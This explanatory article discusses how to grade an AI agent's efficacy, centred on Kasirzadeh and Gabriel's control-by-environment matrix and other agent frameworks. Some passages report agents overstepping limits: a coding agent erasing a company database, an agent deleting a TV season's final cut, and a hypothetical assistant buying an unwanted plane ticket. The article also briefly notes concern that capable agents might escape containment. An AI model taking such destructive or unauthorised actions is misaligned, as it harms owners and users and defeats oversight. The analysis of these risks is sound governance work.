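# Efficacy as a Separate Dimension in Characterizing AI Agents

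## What is an AI agent's efficacy?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, usually through software tools, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Its efficacy is its ability to perceive and affect its environment. A doorbell system that can only watch the porch has almost no efficacy. The same software has more if it is connected to the front-door lock, because it can then let a stranger in.

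*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses "efficacy" in this technical sense. It describes agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It scores each one separately and calls the set of four scores an agentic profile. Writers on the subject also use "environmental impact" to mean an agent's effects on its surroundings, not energy use or pollution.

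### Models, scaffolds and tool calls

Researchers and companies still disagree about what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI's stresses independence from the user, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's stresses control over the steps, describing systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Neither definition specifies how much such a system can change.

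The parts of an agent are less contentious. The central part is a model, a trained neural network that turns an input, such as a written request, into an output, such as a written reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe that loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating, and they do not count a system without it as an agent. They call the software that runs the loop a "harness" and use "scaffold" only for the added tools and modules. In the looser and more common usage, "scaffold" covers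 both.

A tool is a function that the agent can call, for instance to search the web or send an email, and a tool call is the response that triggers it. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment. The model produces structured text that names the calendar tool and gives the new date. The scaffold recognises this text, runs the tool with whatever login the user has supplied, and passes the result back to the model as input for the next step. The model itself only produces text, which would not move the appointment if nobody had connected it to a calendar.

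### The neighbouring terms

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without outside direction or control. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts voice assistants such as Siri, which ask for the user's input at most steps, with coding agents that can carry out many steps from one prompt. Stein attributes this difference to the system's configuration rather than its tools.

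Goal complexity is how intricate an agent's goals can be, including their subgoals and trade-offs. Switching off a lamp at bedtime is a simple goal. Planning a family holiday on a budget is more complex, because the dates limit the choice of flights and the price of the flights reduces the money left for the hotel. Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which an agent works well. AlphaGo mastered the board game Go but can do nothing else, whereas a chat assistant can translate a letter and explain a tax form.

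Capability and affordances are easy to confuse. Capability is what the underlying model can do with suitable means. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a deployment provides, such as tools, credentials and network access. A good cook in a hotel room without a stove has the capability to make dinner but lacks the affordance. Similarly, Stein points out that ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser tool along with the login, or a code tool along with access tokens.

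Older usage did not separate capability from affordances. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) recounts a 1993 vocabulary in which an agent was "capable" if it had the effectors (the parts that act) its task required. In today's terms, that mostly describes the agent's affordances.

### Why one scale is not enough

Much writing on agents nevertheless uses a single quantity, often called "agenticness". *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025), for example, derives a degree of agenticness from goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and autonomy. This is reasonable as shorthand, because a system that searches for papers, filters them and writes a literature review from one broad request is clearly more of an agent than a chatbot that answers a question.

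Two contrasts from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel show where the shorthand fails. One financial adviser can only recommend trades, while another can execute market transactions worth millions of dollars. Both could run on the same model, follow the same prices and pursue the same goal of a decent return at tolerable risk. A mistaken recommendation doesn't change the client's holdings unless the client acts on it, but the same mistake by the executing system leaves the client owning the position. Similarly, one medical system suggests diagnoses for a physician to review, while another administers treatment directly through connected devices. The same wrong inference puzzles the physician using the first system but causes the second to give a patient the wrong treatment.

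Of the four ingredients of agenticness, the two advisers differ only in autonomy. Their goals are equally complex, they face the same market, and nothing in the example makes one more adaptable than the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's executing adviser places its orders autonomously, so the example changes autonomy along with efficacy, but the two can vary separately. A research program that works unattended all night, chooses its own analyses and leaves a list of recommendations in the morning has a lot of autonomy but no direct access to the market. A program that places each order only after the client approves it has less autonomy, but its orders move real money. The research program could easily score higher on agenticness, so the score would not help anyone decide which of the two needs a spending limit.

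Adding up an agent's scores on separate dimensions can hide differences in efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score each dimension from 0 to 5 and do not sum the scores. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 chat model from Anthropic, 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it has tools. The totals would be nearly equal, 14 for the car and 13 for the chat model, because the car's lower generality cancels out its higher efficacy and leaves it ahead only by its extra point for autonomy. But being able only to drive does not make the car less dangerous to a pedestrian.

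Efficacy may deserve a bigger weight on a single scale, but the right weights would depend on the question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie autonomy to how closely people should supervise an agent, goal complexity to how hard it is to verify that the agent is doing what its principal wanted, and generality to whether rules should cover one sector or many. Someone deciding how to supervise, verify or regulate an agent would need the separate scores behind the weighted total.

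Ordinary users face the same gap. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues on "prompt gambling", in which people hesitated to give an agent an instruction because they could not tell how extensively it might act. Some of that uncertainty concerns autonomy, but part of it is clearly about efficacy, because users don't know what the agent will affect if they submit the instruction.

The question has also become more pressing as agents have gained tools that change things. Stein gathered 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. He sorted them into tools for perception, reasoning and action. Action tools, which edit files, send emails or otherwise modify something, rose from 27% to 65% of use over those 16 months. Stein estimated use from downloads of a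 subset of the tools, so the figures don't measure what agents did with them. Most of the action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, although some can move money.

A separate efficacy score lets developers and regulators match safeguards to risk. They can require little of a system that can change almost nothing and much more of one that can do lasting harm.

### From a requirement to a grade

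Acting on an environment has been part of the definition of an agent for decades. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors ...". The 2020 edition replaces "effectors" with "actuators" but keeps the requirement to act. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) quotes both definitions.

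In its plain form, the requirement hardly separates agents from other software, though that was its purpose. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program is an agent. They therefore required that an agent act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later. This excludes a payroll program, whose output normally doesn't affect what it reads next, but includes a thermostat, which switches on the heating and then senses a warmer room. Franklin and Graesser accepted that their broad definition counts thermostats and even bacteria as agents. They also recognized that whether something is an agent depends on its environment. For example, a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a place without light. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's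 efficacy also depends on the environment, since one model can have very different efficacy in different environments and with different tools.

Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents* (1999), calls an agent's ability to act its "effectoric capability" and formalizes it simply. Let $S$ be the set of states the environment can be in and $A$ the set of actions available to the agent. The function $env(s, a)$ gives the set of states that could follow if the agent performs action $a$ in state $s$. It gives a set rather than a single state because an agent normally has only partial control. For example, a thermostat may turn on the heater, but the room stays cold because somebody has left the door open. Actions also have preconditions, as in Wooldridge's example "purchase a Ferrari", which fails without the funds.

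One natural way to write the bare requirement in this notation is that $env(s, a) \neq env(s, a')$ for some state $s$ and two actions $a$ and $a'$. In words, the agent's choice of action must sometimes make a difference to what can happen next. A thermostat meets this condition, and so does the control system of a nuclear reactor, which Wooldridge mentions in the same passage as a more complex system of the same kind. The condition therefore does not distinguish between them.

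Grading two agents by efficacy requires knowing which states each can bring about and how much the states matter to people. The formalism does not represent how much those states matter. Counting actions is not an adequate substitute, because a controller with two actions, "open the dam" and "leave it shut", can do far more damage than a word processor with two hundred.

This older literature contains an earlier version of the medical contrast. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field, built to help physicians treat blood infections. It took facts from a user and returned its conclusions to the user. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) presents MYCIN as the opposite of an agent situated in an environment because it only advised a third party. The textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, however,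 counts a diagnostic advising system as an agent even though people mediate its perceptions and actions.

If efficacy is graded rather than treated as a yes-or-no requirement, a hospital can plan its precautions without first settling whether MYCIN deserves the word "agent". MYCIN gets a low score, and a machine that infuses the antibiotic gets a higher one. Franklin and Graesser had already suggested that one might classify agents "by the range and effectiveness of their actions", but they listed this among many possible schemes and did not develop it.

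Newer frameworks tend to keep the requirement that an agent be able to affect its environment, but they also grade this ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an entity unable to influence any environment is not an agent, and they grade efficacy from E.0, for systems that only observe, up to E.5. Bent requires a measurable effect on the environment and also grades "environmental interaction", though mainly by how flexibly a system can choose and combine its actions rather than by how much those actions matter.

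The wording of the definition also affects the grade. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions but describes efficacy as the ability to "directly interact" with an environment. On a strict reading, MYCIN would have no efficacy, because it affects the world only through the people it advises. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a system some credit for such indirect influence.

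## How does the agentic-profile framework grade efficacy?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's efficacy by judging how much the agent can change within its environment and how much that environment matters to human life and well-being. They combine the two judgements in a table that gives a grade from E.0 to E.5. They set out the method in an April 2025 preprint, and a version appeared in *Nature* in August 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026).

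### Levels of control

The scale for control has four levels, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call levels of causal impact. An agent at the "observation only" level can watch its environment but cannot alter it. A "constrained" (or "minor impact") agent has few actions, or its actions have little effect. Its changes are local and temporary, and affect only particular features of the environment. An "intermediate" agent can make substantial and lasting changes across several features or systems, and may leave the environment in a new stable state that it would not otherwise have reached. A "comprehensive" agent can reshape its environment in many respects and has nearly full control over it.

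A greenhouse can illustrate all four levels. A camera that counts tomatoes only observes, and a system that can open one vent for a few minutes is constrained. A system that runs the heating, water and light for a whole season has intermediate impact, because it determines which plants survive. A system that can also clear and replant the beds and rebuild the greenhouse has comprehensive impact.

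The definitions mix the number of an agent's actions with the size of their effects. A constrained agent has a limited set of actions *or* actions of limited impact, while an intermediate agent has an extensive set *or* more powerful actions. The two-action dam controller therefore fits both levels, though the size of its effects seems the better guide to its grade. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that the levels could be separated by cut-offs on empowerment, a measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. However, they base their own grades on the verbal descriptions.

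### Kinds of environment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by how long a changed state lasts, whether anyone can reverse it, and what it means for others. As a starting point, they propose three types:

- **Simulated:** the agent works inside a strictly bounded artificial space, which its operators can often reset.
- **Mediated:** the agent can influence the world outside a simulation, but only through people who interpret its output, make a decision or act on it.
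- **Physical:** the agent handles tangible objects without a person in between, and its changes persist and may be irreversible.

The same greenhouse software could work in any of the three. It might control a computer model of a greenhouse, send advice to a gardener, or operate the vents itself.

The two scales overlap because both depend partly on how long changes last. Lasting change helps distinguish intermediate from constrained impact, and physical from simulated environments. If the operators reset a simulation every evening, an agent inside it will struggle to get past the constrained level, however skilled it is. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes the general problem for risk matrices, which are tables that combine ratings such as likelihood and severity into one level of risk. When two ratings are strongly correlated, they carry little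 more information than one alone, and combining them can exaggerate the risk.

### The matrix and its arithmetic

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two scales as follows:

| Level of control | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

The agentic-profile framework reserves E.5 for systems such as fully autonomous humanoid robots and controllers of critical infrastructure, which it describes as needing the most rigorous oversight.

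They do not state a formula, but a simple one reproduces every grade above the bottom row. Let $c$ be the level of control, with 1 for constrained, 2 for intermediate and 3 for comprehensive. Let $v$ be the environment, with 0 for simulated, 1 for mediated and 2 for physical. Then

$$E = c + v.$$

An agent with intermediate control of a physical environment scores $2 + 2 = 4$, or E.4. Agents that only observe score 0 in every environment.

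Moving up one level of control therefore raises the grade exactly as much as moving up one level of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a constrained agent in a physical environment gets the same E.3 as an intermediate agent in a mediated one. They take this to show how an environment can amplify limited capabilities. The formula also gives E.3 to an agent with comprehensive control of a simulation, a case they do not discuss. For example, software that fully controls a simulated greenhouse gets the same grade as software that can only open one vent in a real one.

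### Can ordinal levels be added?

The levels on both scales are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Finishing positions in a race are also ordinal: a runner who comes first and then third has the same total as one who comes second twice, but the positions don't show who ran the two races in less time. Krisper, following Stevens's classification of scales, objects to arithmetic on such levels because the numbers are only labels for categories. Krisper argues that nobody would try to multiply "high risk" by "moderate impact", yet the same operation looks sensible once 3 and 2 replace the words.

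The nine cells of the efficacy matrix above the observation row form 36 pairs. In 27 of them, one cell is higher on at least one scale and no lower on the other, so it should get the higher grade whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. In the other nine, one agent has more control and the other works in a more consequential environment, so the order of the levels doesn't determine which gets the higher grade. These comparisons depend on the arithmetic, and adding the levels makes five of the pairs equal and ranks the other four.

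The grades depend on how the environments are numbered. If the environments counted for 0, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2, their order would stay the same, but the three cells that now share E.3 would get different scores. Constrained control of a physical environment would score 5, intermediate control of a mediated environment 4, and comprehensive control of a simulation 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no argument for using equal steps, and they acknowledge that the relative weights of the three environments may need adjusting for particular uses.

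One reasonable defence of adding levels is that each step might stand for a multiplication. Suppose each step of control makes an agent's effects ten times larger, and each step of environment makes effects of a given size matter ten times more. The total would then be proportional to $10^c \times 10^v = 10^{c+v}$, so adding the levels would amount to adding exponents. Carmakers already do roughly this. Krisper describes how engineers using the safety standard ISO 26262 rate a hazard's severity, the driver's exposure to it and how controllable it is, all on roughly logarithmic scales, and add up the ratings. A sum of 7 puts the component in safety class A, and each further point moves it up one class, so a sum of 10 puts it in class D, which has the strictest requirements.

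For the efficacy matrix, this defence would require evidence that moving up one level of control multiplies the stakes by about as much as moving up one level of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel neither claim this nor tie their levels to measurable quantities. Krisper objects that even in the car industry, a small change to a borderline rating can move a component from class D to class C and halve the work of developing it.

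Coarse levels can mislead even when the underlying quantities are known. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week, or about 26 litres a year, with a plane that leaks 100 litres every half-year, or 200 litres a year. On Krisper's four-point scales, the car gets 2 for the amount and 3 for the frequency, while the plane gets 4 and 1. Krisper multiplies the ratings, which makes the car look worse by 6 to 4. Adding them, as in the efficacy matrix, gives both a 5.

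Some ways of combining ratings need only their order. One is to take the highest rating, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). If a computer system holds contract files whose disclosure would do moderate harm and routine files whose disclosure would do little, the whole system is rated "moderate". This works because both ratings are on the same scale of harm. It would not work for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, because "intermediate" and "mediated" cannot be ranked against each other.

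A simpler remedy is to report the two levels side by side, as in "intermediate control, physical environment". This is longer than "E.4", but it lets a regulator decide how much each part should count. The single grade is still adequate for a first sorting, because an E.5 agent ranks above an E.1 agent under any sensible weighting. It is least reliable in the middle of the range, where agents with quite different powers share a grade.

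Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that many organisations had adopted risk matrices although little research had rigorously tested whether they improved risk management. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also report no test of their own table, such as a check of whether it improves decisions or whether two assessors would give the same agent the same grade.

### Four published profiles

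Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply their framework to AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's self-driving car. The two chat models date from 2022 and 2024, and AlphaGo is older, so the profiles are best read as illustrations of the method rather than a guide to current agents.

| System | Efficacy | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | E.1 | A.3 | GC.2 | G.1 |
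| ChatGPT-3.5 | E.2 | A.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | E.3 | A.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo | E.4 | A.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but people start and end the games and deal with technical problems, so its autonomy is graded A.3. It has one goal, winning, which takes a long sequence of moves (GC.2), and it can play only Go (G.1). ChatGPT-3.5 is less autonomous, because a person has to set each task and check the result, but it can handle complicated requests in many fields. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can carry out longer sequences of actions and coordinate several objectives. Waymo's car drives without human control in most situations and balances safety, speed and comfort, but it can only do driving tasks. Efficacy and goal complexity rise almost together down the table, but we can't tell from four hand-picked systems whether that holds generally.

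The paper gives each system's efficacy grade but not the cell it came from. The descriptions make the cell clear for three systems. AlphaGo's E.1 can only mean constrained control of a simulated environment. ChatGPT-3.5 acts through the people who read its answers, so its E.2 means constrained control of a mediated environment. Waymo's car acts directly on the physical world, so its E.4 means intermediate control of a physical environment.

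Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to classify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe its environment as primarily mediated, but add that it can affect the world more directly through computer operations such as calls to other software. Its E.3 grade could therefore mean intermediate control of a mediated environment or constrained control of a physical one. Neither description fits a program that clicks "submit" on a web form, because no person passes the action on and the program doesn't handle a physical object.

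### Why AlphaGo counts as constrained

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit AlphaGo with complete mastery of its domain but treat it as constrained, because it can affect only the results of games and cannot change the rules or structure of Go. This grade can seem odd at first, since they describe an agent's capability within an environment as the control it can exercise over outcomes, and a program that beats the best human players surely has a great deal of control over the outcome of a game.

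Control in this sense means how much of the environment an agent can alter, not how reliably it gets the result it wants. A beginner at the same board has the same legal moves as AlphaGo, so a program that played as badly as the beginner would presumably also get E.1.

Waymo's car fits this reasoning less well. It cannot change the traffic laws, just as AlphaGo cannot change the rules of Go, yet it has intermediate control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel justify its high grade by its lasting effects on traffic, which are hard to reverse and have real consequences for passengers and other vehicles. But these same properties make its environment physical, so they appear to raise the car's grade on both scales.

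AlphaGo's low grade is still sensible for deciding on safeguards. If its mastery counted as comprehensive control, AlphaGo would get E.3 and tie with a chat model that can operate a computer. This tie would arise because the matrix uses equal steps, so complete power over a sealed simulation gets the same grade as limited power over the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that agents in fully contained environments may need only basic controls, because any harm generally stays inside. They also mention researchers' concern that highly capable agents might escape such containment. That concern is a reason to give these agents some weight, but hardly a reason to rank a Go program alongside a robot.

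### Agents that act directly on data and money

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix has no clear place for one of the examples they use to introduce efficacy, a financial adviser that executes trades. The adviser's environment isn't simulated, because the money is real, and it isn't physical, because the agent touches no tangible object. It also isn't mediated, because no person stands between the agent's order and the trade.

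This gap matters because direct digital action is much of what software agents do. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the whole final cut of a Swedish reality competition's next season. Payment tools are spreading too. Stein counted 47 public servers offering them to agents in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, though these figures count published software rather than payments.

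Stretching the physical category to cover such cases would leave nothing in the simulated category. If a database counts as physical because it is a pattern of charge or magnetism in a machine, so does AlphaGo's board. Stretching the mediated category is more plausible, since money in an account doesn't move any objects until somebody spends it, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to lean this way with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But their definition also requires the agent's influence to pass through people, who reduce risk because they can refuse. The owner of a deleted database did not interpret, decide or carry out anything, so nobody had a chance to refuse.

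If both financial advisers count as mediated and have the same level of control, they get the same grade, and the difference that efficacy was supposed to capture is lost. An assessor could restore it by raising the adviser that executes trades from constrained to intermediate control, which would give it E.3 and leave the adviser that only recommends at E.2. That would be a workaround, because the two might manage the same portfolio and differ only in whether a client has to approve each trade.

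Other classifications do include digital action. *Physical AI* (2026) separates physical agents, which act through a body, from digital agents, which act mainly on information and affect the physical world only through an external system. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) sorts agents by whether they mainly change digital states, physical states or the state of a person. Because it sorts agents by what they work on and not by how much harm they could do, it groups simulated physical states with real ones, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep separate.

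The closest match to the missing category is in NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 summary of a workshop with about 140 experts. It lists the ways tools let a model affect its environment directly. These include "software extensions", such as access to a calendar or a social media account, and "physical extensions", such as a robotic arm. The list also has separate entries for running code and logging in to accounts, but it does not rank the tools by consequence.

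A fourth column for digital action would therefore be easy to add to the efficacy matrix but hard to place, because no fixed order of digital and physical environments is right for every case. If digital action ranked below physical action, an agent able to erase a hospital's only copy of its patient records could get a lower grade than a robot vacuum cleaner with the same level of control. If it ranked above, an agent that renames holiday photos could outrank a robot that carries hot soup.

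Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's underlying criteria work better for these cases than their three types do. Losing the only copy of the hospital's records is lasting, irreversible and serious for other people, whether the records are on paper or digital. An assessor who graded environments directly on persistence, reversibility and consequences would not need to ask whether they were physical.

### Agents that only observe

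Efficacy includes the ability to perceive an environment, but perception alone does not raise a system's grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign E.0 to every observation-only system because it has no direct causal influence. In the matrix's physical column, the smallest power to act raises the grade three steps, from E.0 to E.3, and almost full control raises it only two more, to E.5.

Disclosing information can do serious harm even if nobody alters it. NIST's 2004 standard rates the potential harm from disclosure separately from the harm of tampering or loss of access. In its example of a law enforcement agency's highly sensitive investigative files, the potential harm from disclosure is "high", a level that can include loss of life, while the potential harm from tampering or loss of access is "moderate". An agent that could read those files but change nothing would be at E.0 if an assessor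 treated read-only access as observation only.

A strict reading of the definitions avoids part of this problem. An agent that passes on what it has seen, such as a camera that alerts a guard, influences people, so it belongs in the mediated column with at least E.2. Very few useful systems would then remain at E.0, because a system that watches but never reports to anyone has little use.

In practice, assessors may confuse E.0 with read-only permissions. NIST's workshop summary gives "deep research", in which an agent searches the open internet, as an example of read-only access. Such an agent typically writes a report for somebody, so it is mediated in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, much like ChatGPT-3.5. Its efficacy grade would still not reflect the sensitivity of what it reads. A company that gives an agent access to its staff's medical files needs a separate privacy assessment, whatever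 the agent's efficacy.

### Speed, scale and reversibility

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a heuristic for use in advance, and call efficacy a "loose proxy" for an agent's causal power. They think a more precise judgement requires analysis of the particular system and the sector it works in. They also want industry practitioners, safety researchers and governance bodies to help refine the method, and suggest it could also include speed, scale and reversibility.

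Each of these would change how some of the cases above compare. Speed matters for the database that disappeared in nine seconds, because a person watching the screen would hardly have had time to object. Scale matters for chat models. The matrix puts a thermostat at E.3, one grade above ChatGPT-3.5, because it makes small, temporary changes to a physical room without asking anyone. But the matrix doesn't record the number of users, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users greatly increases their efficacy.

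Reversibility may be the most useful addition for digital agents. With the same tools, an agent could delete a database that has a recent backup, which might take somebody an afternoon to fix, or delete the only copy, which could put a company out of business. Stein similarly proposes that future work on classifying tools distinguish actions by their duration, reversibility and consequences, perhaps differently for each sector.

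Adding speed, scale and reversibility to the sum would make its existing weakness worse. The matrix already needs an exchange rate between its two scales, control and environment. With five scales it would need four exchange rates, and a high score for speed could offset a low one for scale without anyone having decided that it should. The three added factors would be more useful as separate entries beside the grade, where a hospital or a bank could set a limit on each.

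## How do other frameworks score an agent's impact?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's power over its environment as a separate dimension. Most other frameworks also mention the environment, but they score different things: whether the agent affects it directly or through a person, how complicated it is, how skilfully the agent handles it, or how tightly the agent's software is contained. Two frameworks can therefore rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

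### Directness and complexity

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without detailed instructions. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if built for one measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human".

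The directness of an impact is separate from its size. An agent that switches on a desk lamp unaided has a fully direct impact. An agent that drafts shutdown orders for a power station, which an engineer then signs, has a less direct one, although far more depends on it. Chan and colleagues write that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, with some overlap with the other three characteristics. In their scheme, "impact" therefore largely means acting without a person in the loop.

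Chan and colleagues do consider the extent of an agent's effects in one example. They describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but not agents in their sense, because the robots work strictly inside the factory and affect only the product. This judgement is reasonable, but none of their four characteristics measures how confined an agent's effects are. The judgement is hard to derive from directness, since a welding robot acts on a car body with nobody in between. Underspecification might explain it, because such robots usually follow a fixed program, but that is not the reason Chan and colleagues give.

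*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), an OpenAI white paper, divides agenticness into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Only environmental complexity refers to the environment by name, and it grades the conditions under which a system can succeed. An environment counts as more complex if, for example, it spans several fields, involves several parties or requires many tools. In the paper's example, a program that plays every board game expertly scores higher than one that plays only chess, although neither changes anything beyond the board.

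"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" treats impact as a result of agenticness, not as one of its components. It calls agenticness an "impact multiplier" and predicts that AI will affect society sooner and more strongly as systems become more agentic. It also notes that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots, but that independent execution can bring more risk when it has physical consequences, as in a driverless car.

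A hypothetical case in the same white paper shows that their four components leave out what an agent has the authority to do. A user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. Low adaptability or a poor grasp of the goal might explain the mistake, but it cost the user money because the assistant had the authority to spend it. Shavit and colleagues address that authority through safeguards, such as limiting the agent's actions or requiring approval, rather than in their definition.

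This omission is defensible if the aim is only to define an agent. A chess program doesn't become more of an agent when the prize money goes up. But the omission matters when someone uses the degree of agenticness to measure risk, because the cheesecake assistant would get the same score with or without a credit card limit.

### Skill in handling an environment

Bent grades "environmental interaction", mainly how flexibly an agent acts, at three levels. A threshold system chooses from predefined actions, such as a robotic arm that picks up known parts from known places. An intermediate system selects actions to suit the circumstances, such as a delivery robot that steers around obstacles. An advanced system combines actions in new ways in unstructured surroundings, such as a household robot that picks the right utensils for each recipe.

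Bent's worked examples would score very differently on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix. Bent places a standard robot vacuum cleaner at the threshold level. The characters of Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on language models, rank higher, at intermediate to advanced, because they move around, use objects and coordinate with one another. On the matrix, the vacuum cleaner would get E.3 because it is a constrained agent in a physical environment. The Smallville characters would more plausibly get E.1 or E.2 because their actions affect only the simulation.

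Both rankings are useful. Flexibility helps indicate how hard an agent's behavior will be to predict, which matters when researchers choose a test for it. It is a poor guide to the damage the agent could do, since the two-action dam controller would be at Bent's lowest level.

Bent also grades autonomy separately, by how well a system handles errors and surprises without outside guidance. But Bent expects autonomy and environmental interaction to rise together, because an agent that is better at understanding and manipulating its surroundings can operate alone for longer.

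### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, draw a firmer line. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from the agent's capability and the environment it operates in. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user:

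- **Operator:** the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads, and the user gives feedback and direction.
- **Approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent.
- **Observer:** the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot steer it.

The example used to illustrate the levels keeps one agent's model, tools and environment fixed and changes only the user's role. The user wants a report on how people in the United States use generative AI. At the lowest level, the agent suggests search queries while the user does the planning. At the highest, the agent finds the literature, analyses the data and writes the report alone. The agent has the same tools throughout, so the levels cannot measure what it is able to affect.

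Feng and colleagues treat the power to modify an environment as part of "agency", which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only call a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes calculations in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Their distinction between agency and autonomy is close to the one between efficacy and autonomy, but they propose no levels of agency. A grade for agency would also have to cover the capacity to form intentions, which efficacy leaves out.

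Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to state the highest level of autonomy at which a given agent may run. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding, for example, a tool that can manipulate a database. They reason that the new tool creates more situations in which the agent may seek approval. The tool therefore matters because it changes how the agent interacts with its user, and the certificate would not state how much damage a faulty database command could do. Feng and colleagues do recognise that such damage matters, since they allow that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment that shields the outside world.

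### Impact as a part of autonomy

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead divide autonomy into two parts, impact and oversight. They developed their method for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models, and chose five attributes that a reader can look up in an application's source code.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
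|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Protected container | Internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, but with a limit | No limit |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user | Consults the user on when to stop | Never consults the user |
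| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The method, called code inspection, works because AutoGen developers state many of these choices as settings. One setting determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only at termination, or never. Another determines whether its code runs inside a Docker container, which is isolated to protect the rest of the computer. To score actions, a rater checks whether the developer has switched off the agent's ability to run code. If that ability is still on, the application gets the highest score.

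Code inspection lets a rater assess an agent without running it. This is cheap, avoids the risk of a dangerous test and lets developers find problems before release. But the rater cannot see behaviour that emerges only in use, or how users respond to the agent. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses interactions between user and agent, which they think determine the level of autonomy.

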